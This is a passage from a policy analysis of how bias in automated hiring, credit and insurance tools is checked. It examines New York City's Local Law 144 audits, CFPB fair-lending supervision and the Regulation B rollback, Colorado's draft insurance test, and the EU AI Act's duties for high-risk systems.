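Lawsuits examine what happened to real applicants, including the cut-off the employer used and what recruiters did next. They can also raise harms that a standard bias test leaves out. For example, one plaintiff suing Workday alleges a penalty for an employment gap caused by cancer treatment. A court can order compensation for past harm, which an advance test cannot provide, and settlements such as SafeRent's can change a product for people who never sued.

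The threat of a lawsuit may also lead other companies to test. If it does, the federal retreat should have reduced testing. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad audits of their employment practices in recent years. One also reported more interest over the past two years in combined analyses of race, sex and age, including effects on white men, a group whose complaints the EEOC's current chair has encouraged. Both changes fit the idea that employers test for what they expect to be sued over. But these are the impressions of a few consultants, and employers may also have cut audits to save money.

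But lawsuits are slow. Two of the three features now in dispute in Mobley's case against Workday came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, after he had sued. Even if the plaintiffs win, they may each have to prove their own damages, and by then some will have spent years applying for jobs through the same tools.

The cost also determines which cases reach court. Few rejected applicants can pay for lawyers and a statistician, so most depend on a public agency or on lawyers who expect to earn a fee by representing a large group. The result can then depend on how well those lawyers do their job. In January 2026, Lin said evidence indicated that Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

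Many people never find out that they have something to complain about. The Black applicants whom the pymetrics models recommended less often could not see the selection rates, so they could not ask an employer to justify the gap.

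## New York City's mandatory hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its record, the main evidence of how such a mandate works in practice, is mostly poor, but many of the faults come from choices that another legislature could avoid.

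### What the law requires

The law's text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. It applies only if these tools "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening job applicants or choosing employees for promotion. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

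The employer or agency that uses the tool must make sure it is audited. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the vendor may arrange the audit but is not responsible for it. Wright and colleagues point out that a city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere. If the call-centre employer hires in New York, it is therefore responsible for the audit of a model that only the developer can fully inspect.

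The department's rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), requires the auditor to calculate selection rates (or the share scoring above the median) and impact ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic category, and for each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, an audit can contain 23 ratios. The employer must post these ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each category, the number whose race or sex is unknown, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool. If the auditor leaves out the ratio for a very small group, the posted summary must still give that group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

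The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other discrimination laws still apply, and the department passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The idea behind Local Law 144 was that disclosure would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for fairer ones.

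Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses. NYU Langone, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, objected in a comment published on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the wait would prolong staff shortages. In practice the delay is small, because an employer can put one general notice on its careers page and, ten business days later, use the tool for every vacancy from then on. But an applicant who goes straight to a job advertisement may never see that notice.

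The notice must also explain how to request another selection process, if one is available. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates it. Under the rule, employers do not have to provide an alternative, so they may refuse an applicant's request.

Employers face a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a new violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but add that the law does not specify whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting. If each applicant who gets no notice counts as a separate violation, a large employer could owe millions.

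### How the definition narrowed

The Council did not define "substantially assist". The department did so after two rounds of public comment, and its final rule recognises only three situations. The employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The same call-centre score can therefore fall inside or outside the law:

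| How the employer uses the score | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off and considers nothing else | Yes |
| Score counts for 40%, CV for 30%, interview for 30% | Yes |
| Score counts for 50%, interview for 50% | No |
| Score counts for 30%, CV for 35%, interview for 35% | No |

Few employers assign weights this precisely. If a recruiter receives 5,000 applications ranked by software and reads only the first 100, the ranking has ruled out the other 4,900, but the employer may say that the recruiter treats it as one factor among several. That argument would have been harder to make under the Council's wording alone.

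The rule also counts people as candidates only once they have applied for a specific job. Software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply is exempt, so the law does not cover discrimination when employers decide who hears about a job.

Groves and colleagues (2024) analysed the public comments on the rule. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study, industry lobbying shaped both the definition of a covered tool and the law's focus on race and sex alone. However, at least one change did not favour employers, as the final rule slightly widened the law by dropping a third condition from a draft definition of machine learning.

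### 391 employers and "null compliance"

Wright and colleagues tested whether an ordinary job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs.

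Students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

Wright and colleagues explain why these figures do not establish widespread violations. An employer with no report on its website may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have put the report somewhere the students did not look, or may have seen the results and decided to keep them private. The researchers call this "null compliance", a situation in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is lawful. Outsiders can count the employers that publish, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing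 how many employers the law covers.

The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The posted audits were strikingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8, removed it before the students began, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but all of this is what one would expect if employers had done so.

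Employers have a reason to hide their audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 can help a claimant start a lawsuit, and the law doesn't protect employers that disclose one. The theoretical maximum penalty for a year without an audit is higher than the $365,000 that iTutorGroup paid to settle its age discrimination case, but it deters only employers that expect the city to impose it.

### What 116 published audits contain

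Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits (a report can cover several tools or jobs). Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine ratios out of 386, and with Gerchick and colleagues' own remark that the audits generally report ratios above 0.8, mainly because the 53% is a share of audits rather than of individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which equal 1.0 by definition because they belong to the most-selected group in each comparison. If each of the other 20 independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one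 low ratio. The two studies also cover different periods, and Wright and colleagues analysed only 13 distinct reports.

The 53% does not measure the share of tools that discriminate, because some low ratios probably come from small groups and the rule does not require a significance test. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

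High ratios are unreliable too, because 83% of the audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those applicants were counted in one group, but 28% if they had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants.

The rule allows audits to use invented "test data" instead of real applicants' records when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1.0 and the tool will pass, even if it gives every real woman the lowest score.

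The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set no standards for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop. It advises employers that do not collect applicants' race or sex that they may use test data if their records are insufficient, and it forbids auditors to infer the missing information. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its real results by not asking applicants their race or sex.

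Employers and auditors also broke clear rules or followed them only loosely. In 86% of the audits, the date the employer began using the tool was missing, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1.0, which is impossible under the rule's formula. The researchers looked for 2024 audits to follow 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13, though some employers may have stopped using the tool. Other employers posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

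Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools appeared to include results from the same analyses. The rule lets an employer use pooled data if it contributes its own records or is using the tool for the first time.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells the bias audits that the law requires and produced several of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues criticise.

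The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested 311, the city's public helpline, by calling to make complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, few applicants could make a useful complaint, because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who received no notice is unlikely to know.

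The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations of the audit rules, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These possible violations do not show that any tool was biased. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

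The choice of companies was also a weakness, because all 32 came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, and did not check those that had posted no audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point carries little weight, because a department that relies on complaints is unlikely to find violations that nobody reports. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and stricter reviews of audits. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

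Whether the department could have done more depends partly on what the law allows. Wright and colleagues wrote that it gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used that power.

### What changed in 2026

The law does not appear to have changed. In late August 2026, DCWP's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the 2021 law, the 2023 rule and the original guidance, with no amendment or penalty. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but places no new duty on private employers.

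The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division for data-heavy investigations, and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Levine's plan for AI stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). This could reverse the department's policy of waiting for complaints. But much of its recent work concerns prices and subscriptions, and hiring audits will have to compete with that work for investigators.

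### Which faults belong to this law

New York's experience counts against mandated testing in general only where a better-drafted law would run into the same trouble.

| Part of the law | What went wrong in New York | What another law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers decide whether their tool is covered | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result |
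| Metric | Auditors report race and sex only, and use the median for tools that score people | Add other characteristics and the employer's real cut-off |
| Data | Audits can rest on pooled or invented records | Require the employer's own results once it has enough of them |
| Enforcement | The city waits for complaints and has no list of audits | Make employers register an audit before they use a tool, and check a random sample |

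Wright and colleagues recommend the change in scope, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend registration. Together, the two changes would remove much of the null compliance, because a covered tool with no registered audit would clearly violate the law. The department would still have to find unregistered tools, which it could do by asking vendors' customers or inspecting large employers.

In January 2023, before the law took effect, Holistic AI warned the department that the test based on the median could give misleading results for certain patterns of scores. Holistic AI went on to become one of the most frequent auditors. The department did not act on the advice, although it could have fixed the metric without abandoning the mandate.

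It is harder to blame New York for missing demographic data, because applicants may decline to state their race under any law, and an auditor who infers it will make errors. A regulator can require better questions and realistic error ranges, but the audit results for many small groups will remain uncertain.

Employers under a mandate elsewhere would also fear lawsuits. A legislature could protect employers from lawsuits if they publish a problem and then correct it, though this would somewhat disadvantage the people already harmed. It could also have employers report confidentially to a regulator, but applicants and researchers would then lose access to the information.

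Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Employers could then no longer satisfy the law by publishing a very bad result. But a minimum would also make a bad result more damaging to reveal, and encourage employers to choose the data or the cut-off that produces a passing ratio. An employer that adjusted its decisions by race to reach the minimum could face a claim of disparate treatment. A more moderate rule would require an employer with a low ratio to justify its tool, as in a disparate-impact case, and to search for a less discriminatory alternative.

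### What the law achieved

Before the law, outsiders rarely saw figures on how hiring software treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues built a public dataset from 116 audits, and they could find defects only because employers had to publish their audit results.

The law also created work for at least 11 auditing firms. Their early audits were often weak, but a stricter law would depend on such firms, and New York's reports now show in detail which instructions auditors need.

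Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. They have a little evidence of this from one company, which told them that it uses such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools reduces bias from software almost by definition, but it may not help applicants, who then depend on recruiters whose decisions nobody has audited. One commenter on the draft rule complained that recruiters spend ten seconds on a CV and record no reasons. Wright and colleagues propose that employers also report results for the process they would use instead of the software. Without those figures, an applicant who finds a ratio of 0.75 on a careers page cannot tell whether a human recruiter would be any fairer.

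## Regular examination of lenders and insurers

US law lets bank regulators inspect a lender that nobody has accused of anything, a practice called supervision. New York's department, by contrast, waited for complaints and received few. Black and colleagues think that lenders' fair-lending programmes, which exist to comply with the laws against credit discrimination, are probably the longest-running attempt to make algorithms fair in practice.

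The main laws are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers every kind of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is one of the regulators that enforce them. Examiners go to a lender's offices and look for evidence of discrimination, including in its models and its records of testing them. If they find a weakness, the regulator tells the lender to correct it and can start formal enforcement if the lender does not.

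Suppose a bank's credit-card model approves fewer Black applicants than White ones. A rejected applicant who sues has to allege a gap she cannot see. An annual audit like New York's would make the gap public, but the bank could keep using the model. An examiner can see the bank's records before any lawsuit, ask why the bank turned down a less biased model, and check later whether anything has changed.

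Regulators keep examinations confidential so that banks will speak openly. Applicants therefore never learn the results, and outsiders cannot tell whether an examiner was too lenient. The credit laws also apply only to lenders, so they do not cover a company that sells credit scores to banks, much as New York's law does not cover the developers of hiring tools.

### How a lender tests a model

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how this works. Procedures differed, but most had the same stages, which the credit-card model can illustrate.

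1. **Risk rating.** The bank first decides how thoroughly to test. A model that approves customers or sets their interest rate gets the deepest review, while one that forecasts how many people will phone the bank may get very little.
2. **Review of variables.** Staff check whether any input is a protected characteristic or an obvious proxy for one, and whether it has a sensible connection with repaying debt. Some lenders sort variables into red (forbidden), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). Missed payments would probably be green.
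3. **Disparity test.** The bank infers applicants' race from names and addresses and compares results. If the model approves 60% of White and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.75. Some lenders also divide the gap in average scores by the standard deviation of all scores. With averages of 680 and 650 and a standard deviation of 60, this gives 0.5.
4. **Search for an alternative.** The usual method is to remove one variable, retrain the model, put the variable back and remove the next. With 40 variables, this produces 40 candidates.
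5. **Business justification.** If a gap remains, the bank writes a memo for the regulator. It lists the variables, the model's performance, the test results and any alternatives, with the reasons for rejecting them.

Removing one variable at a time is a weak way to search for a fairer model. If length of employment drives the gap, the age of a person's oldest bank account may carry much of the same information, so removing either one alone changes little. Forty variables allow more than a trillion combinations, and this method tries only 40 of them. A few lenders instead built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest among those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

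One institution did the third stage differently. It compared the model's predicted default rates for Black and White borrowers with their past default rates. If the model did not widen the gap between the two groups, the institution considered the fair-lending risk low. This mainly tests whether the predictions are accurate for each group. It cannot show whether another model would have served the same purpose with a smaller gap, and past defaults may reflect the higher interest rates that some borrowers had to pay.

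### What the examinations changed

Everyone in the study who worked for a covered lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and almost all believed regulators expected them to test their models. Earlier research had found no such consistency at companies outside these laws. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The lawyer worried more about examinations than lawsuits, and said the lender documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. An outside specialist who knew the insurance business had not seen regular bias testing there and expected none unless the law required it.

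Employers have faced disparate-impact claims since 1971, yet nothing suggests that most of them routinely test for bias. The contrast with lenders supports the idea that supervision encourages testing beyond what the threat of a lawsuit does. But lenders also had other reasons to start testing earlier, since they have used statistical models for decades and keep records of who repaid. The interviews are not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

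The interviews have other weaknesses as evidence. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people, largely through their own contacts, and interviewed nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator. Participants may have described their employers' practices too favorably, and the specialists who sell bias testing benefit when people believe lenders need it. Most importantly, the study did not measure lending, so while it is good evidence that large lenders have testing procedures, it does not show that these procedures got Black applicants more loans or better terms.

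The examiners' priorities also limited the testing. ECOA covers age, religion, marital status and several other characteristics, but most testing covered only race and sex. One engineer said lenders had little interest in finding ways to test for the rest because regulators seemed satisfied.

Regulators had never set a standard metric or stated how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap. One engineer doubted they had ever seen two institutions run the tests and the search exactly the same way. Practice converged where the regulator endorsed a method. For example, many lenders infer race by the same technique because the CFPB described it in a 2014 paper.

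Some lenders accepted no loss of performance. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. A participant described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. The same participant called this inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, but they reject a similar loss when accepting it would reduce a racial gap.

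Even a good alternative needs an executive's approval, because the fair-lending team only gives advice, and the business side can reject it and accept the legal risk. One lawyer's firm often ran no statistical test on models built from ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them as normal industry practice. Several participants wanted a clear numerical limit from the CFPB, which would have settled many of these arguments. But a limit might also have stopped methods from improving, since some of the more thorough searches began at lenders that took the lack of instructions as freedom to experiment.

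### Why model builders cannot see the test results

A lender has to avoid disparate impact without committing disparate treatment. Many lenders therefore separate the people who build models from the people who test them. Only the testers may use data on race, so that nobody can accuse the builders of putting race into a model. Some lenders also hide the test results from the builders.

Separating the testers from the builders makes repairs much harder. Suppose most of the credit-card model's gap comes from a variable for how long applicants have lived at their address. The testers find the impact ratio of 0.75 and tell the builders to change the model, but not what is wrong with it. The builders remove something harmless, the testers find the same gap, and the model goes back again. One engineer described this kind of back and forth to Black and colleagues, and another left an employer partly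 because of the separation. The delay may be tolerable with a small model, but a large machine-learning model takes so long to explain to a second team that one lawyer thought the builders should ideally do the testing themselves.

One lender gave its model developers a tool that estimated bias without revealing anyone's race, then limited how often they could use it. Someone who ran it 150 times could infer which model changes were correlated with race. However, developers also use repeated trials to find less discriminatory alternatives.

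The same fear keeps lenders from using race data while a model trains, which rules out many of the stronger fixes that computer scientists have proposed. Black and colleagues disagree with the industry's view that the law forbids this. Some lenders have compromised by training many models without race data and using it only to choose among the finished ones. At one firm, the lawyers accepted this because the data did not directly shape any single model. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on Title VII could make other lawyers more cautious because it treats changes made to alter a racial balance as suspect, although it concerns employment and not credit.

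### How the CFPB stopped looking for disparate impact

The law gave the CFPB the power to examine lenders for disparate impact but let it decide how much to use that power. Even before President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, the agency had announced in a memo that it would not pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". (Redlining means refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there.) According to Black and colleagues, the memo essentially ended the review of lenders for disparate impact.

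The formal change took longer. Regulation B, the CFPB's detailed rules under ECOA, had recognised disparate impact since 1977, calling it the "effects test". On 13 November 2025, the agency proposed removing the test. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed.

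Regulation B's new text states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender still breaks the rule if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking variable as a proxy for race. But if its model uses a postcode because people there often default, without the lender intending to discriminate, Regulation B no longer treats the resulting racial gap as discrimination. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

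The CFPB mainly argues that the old regulation did not match the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled ECOA on the *Griggs* decision and left the effects test alone through 50 years of amendments. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits its purpose. The advocates' case is weakest here, because ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no phrase about effects as plain as the one in Title VII. Their strongest point is that courts have consistently read ECOA to cover disparate impact, as Black and colleagues note.

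A regulation cannot settle that question, because judges now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Fair-housing advocates have challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in federal court in Boston on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

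In the meantime, whether an applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim depends on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants still can under the Fair Housing Act, although the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulations on these claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, an applicant must either persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading or rely on state law, which is strong in states such as New York, Massachusetts and California. *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, legal advice published on Mondaq, therefore warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis altogether.

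The administration also tried to fire nearly two-thirds of the agency's staff, but a federal appeals court blocked the attempt in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In September a judge held that an attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful, after two other judges had ruled similarly (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). These rulings protect the agency's staff and budget, but they do not require examiners to look for disparate impact.

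Ending the supervisory reviews took only a memo, while changing Regulation B, the legal rule behind them, required a public proposal and exposed the agency to lawsuits. If fear of the next examination drove lenders' testing, they should now be testing less, but the interviews took place before the final rule and cannot show whether they are. A later administration could restart the examinations, but a lender that has disbanded its testing team would need time to rebuild it.

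### Colorado's test for insurers

Colorado tried to give insurers the kind of numerical limit that some lenders had wanted. A 2021 law forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, and lets the state's insurance commissioner make rules for the data and models they use (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance released a draft test for life insurers, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. It concerned "external" data, such as credit history, shopping habits, education and social media use, that insurers add to the traditional medical and financial questions.

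Under the draft, an insurer would infer each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability of approval, the model is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × Asian or Pacific Islander + controls

Each group variable is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, so the coefficients b₁ to b₃ compare each group with White applicants. The insurer could control for the type and size of policy, age, gender and tobacco use. It would investigate further only if a gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points.

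Suppose the insurer approves 90% of White applicants and 84% of similar Black applicants. The six-point gap exceeds the five-point limit, so the insurer would have to look for the cause, even though the impact ratio of 0.93 passes the four-fifths rule. If it approved 86% of the Black applicants, the test would stop, although the insurer would still be turning down 14% of them and only 10% of White applicants. The five-point limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule whenever the higher approval rate is above 25%.

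The draft had a second threshold for prices. If an insurer found a significant difference between a group's premiums and those of White customers, it would then check whether the group's premium per $1,000 of cover was at least 5% above the average for all policies. That average includes the group itself, which can hide a gap. If Hispanic customers held 40% of policies and paid $2.12 while everyone else paid $2.00, they would pay 6% more than the others. But they would pay only 3.5% more than the average of about $2.05, so the insurer would pass.

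An insurer that failed either threshold would run two more regressions on the same decisions or premiums. The first would include every variable the insurer used, and the second would add race. If the coefficient of any external variable changed, the draft would classify that variable as unfairly discriminatory and require the insurer to correct the problem.

The reasoning is that a variable acting as a proxy for race will lose some of its apparent influence once race is added to the model. But the draft set no minimum change, and adding a related variable to a regression nearly always moves the other coefficients a little, so almost every variable would fail the test if it were read literally. The test could also miss real proxies. If software decides by a fixed formula and the regression reproduces it well, adding race explains nothing more and the coefficients don't change, however large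 the gap between racial groups. A better test would be whether the variable still predicts deaths, which is what the insurer needs to know, once race is in the model.

The life insurers' trade association called the approach "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*. The final step has serious technical faults, but the state could correct them and keep the thresholds.

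The Colorado Division of Insurance has not adopted any version of the draft testing rule, which would have required the first results by 1 April 2024. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) allowed life insurers to leave testing out of their reports for 2024 and 2025 because no testing rule existed. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* records that in June 2026 the Division extended this waiver to car and health insurers and made it last, for all three kinds of insurer, until the state adopts a test. There are therefore no results to show whether the thresholds work.

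Since October 2025, car and health insurers, as well as life insurers, have had to maintain written policies and controls for detecting racial discrimination in their models. They must also correct any unfair discrimination that testing reveals, as Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) explains. But five years after Colorado's legislature left the testing method to a regulator, there is still no official test, so an insurer can choose a method that is unlikely to reveal much.

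Other insurance regulators are still moving towards examination. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to which the state regulators belong, is widening a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 4 December 2026) reports a proposal that would require insurers to keep testing AI used in underwriting and claims.

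## Duties before deployment in the European Union and US states

New York makes employers responsible for auditing software that only the developer can fully inspect. The European Union's AI Act instead gives most of the work to the developer, who must do it before the first sale. Colorado passed a law with similar aims in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The EU has postponed its duties until December 2027, so neither law has produced evidence on whether such duties reduce discrimination.

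### Which systems the EU law covers

The Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include software that targets job advertisements, filters applications, evaluates candidates, judges creditworthiness, prices life and health insurance, or assesses who qualifies for public benefits. The list appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Unlike the EU Act, New York's law doesn't cover software that decides who hears about a job.

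A developer can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. It cannot claim one if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses their personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. The call-centre tool predicts who will stay, so it counts as high-risk even if recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. In New York, the same tool can fall outside the law if recruiters use the score that way.

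A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. An EU regulator can then look up the exemptions and ask for the reasons, although the database will not show developers that ignored the Act altogether. New York has no similar record of employers that decide its law does not apply to them.

### What the developer must do about bias

Suppose the developer of the call-centre tool wants to start selling it in France in 2028. The developer must first identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, then reduce them through better design as far as is technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before the first sale, it must test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it chose in advance. For example, it might decide in January that the impact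 ratio for women must reach 0.9 for each job, then run the test in March. Setting the threshold first makes it harder to lower after a bad result.

Several other parts of the Act also deal with bias:

| Part of the Act | The developer's duty |
|---|---|
| Article 10, data | Examine the data for training and testing the system for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them |
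| Article 11 and Annex IV, documentation | Record the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed and dated test reports |
| Article 13, instructions | Tell the deployer, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | If the system keeps learning in use, reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence later ones |

None of these provisions sets a maximum gap between groups. The developer chooses the metric and could judge an impact ratio of 0.7 acceptable. The voluntary NIST framework leaves companies the same freedom. Under the Act, however, the developer must keep its documentation for ten years, and an authority can demand it and could then question the 0.7 threshold. The developer must also correct or withdraw a system that does not meet the Act's requirements.

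Article 10 concerns data, but a system built on good data can still predict the wrong thing. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied forecast costs accurately, so checking whether its spending records were complete and representative could easily have missed the problem. The Act also requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure and to document what the system optimises. A careful reviewer would have had good reason to object on reading that the software was meant to find sick patients but predicted spending.

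The Act's duty to look for bias covers more characteristics than New York's audits, which usually examine only race and sex. It applies to any bias likely to lead to discrimination that EU law forbids, which in employment includes discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation.

### What employers and banks must do

The employer that buys the tool must follow the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Someone who begins to suspect discrimination a year later may find that the employer has deleted the logs.

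The Act also requires the employer to monitor the tool according to the developer's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the tool threatens people's fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and alert the developer and the authorities. But if the instructions do not mention selection rates by sex and job, the employer may never calculate them. That would be a serious omission, because gaps in these rates can appear in use even after a developer has tried to remove them, as happened at pymetrics.

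Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, describe whom the system could harm and what the bank would do about it, and send the results to the authorities. The same duty applies to public bodies and to life and health insurers, but not to ordinary private employers. The assessment is a written analysis, so a bank could complete it without measuring any difference in outcomes between groups.

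### Developers of hiring and credit systems assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems used in hiring, credit, insurance and public benefits, the developer does the assessment itself. It checks that its internal procedures comply with the Act, examines the technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration, registers the system and adds the CE mark. The mark indicates that a product meets EU rules, but an employer could easily mistake it for outside approval.

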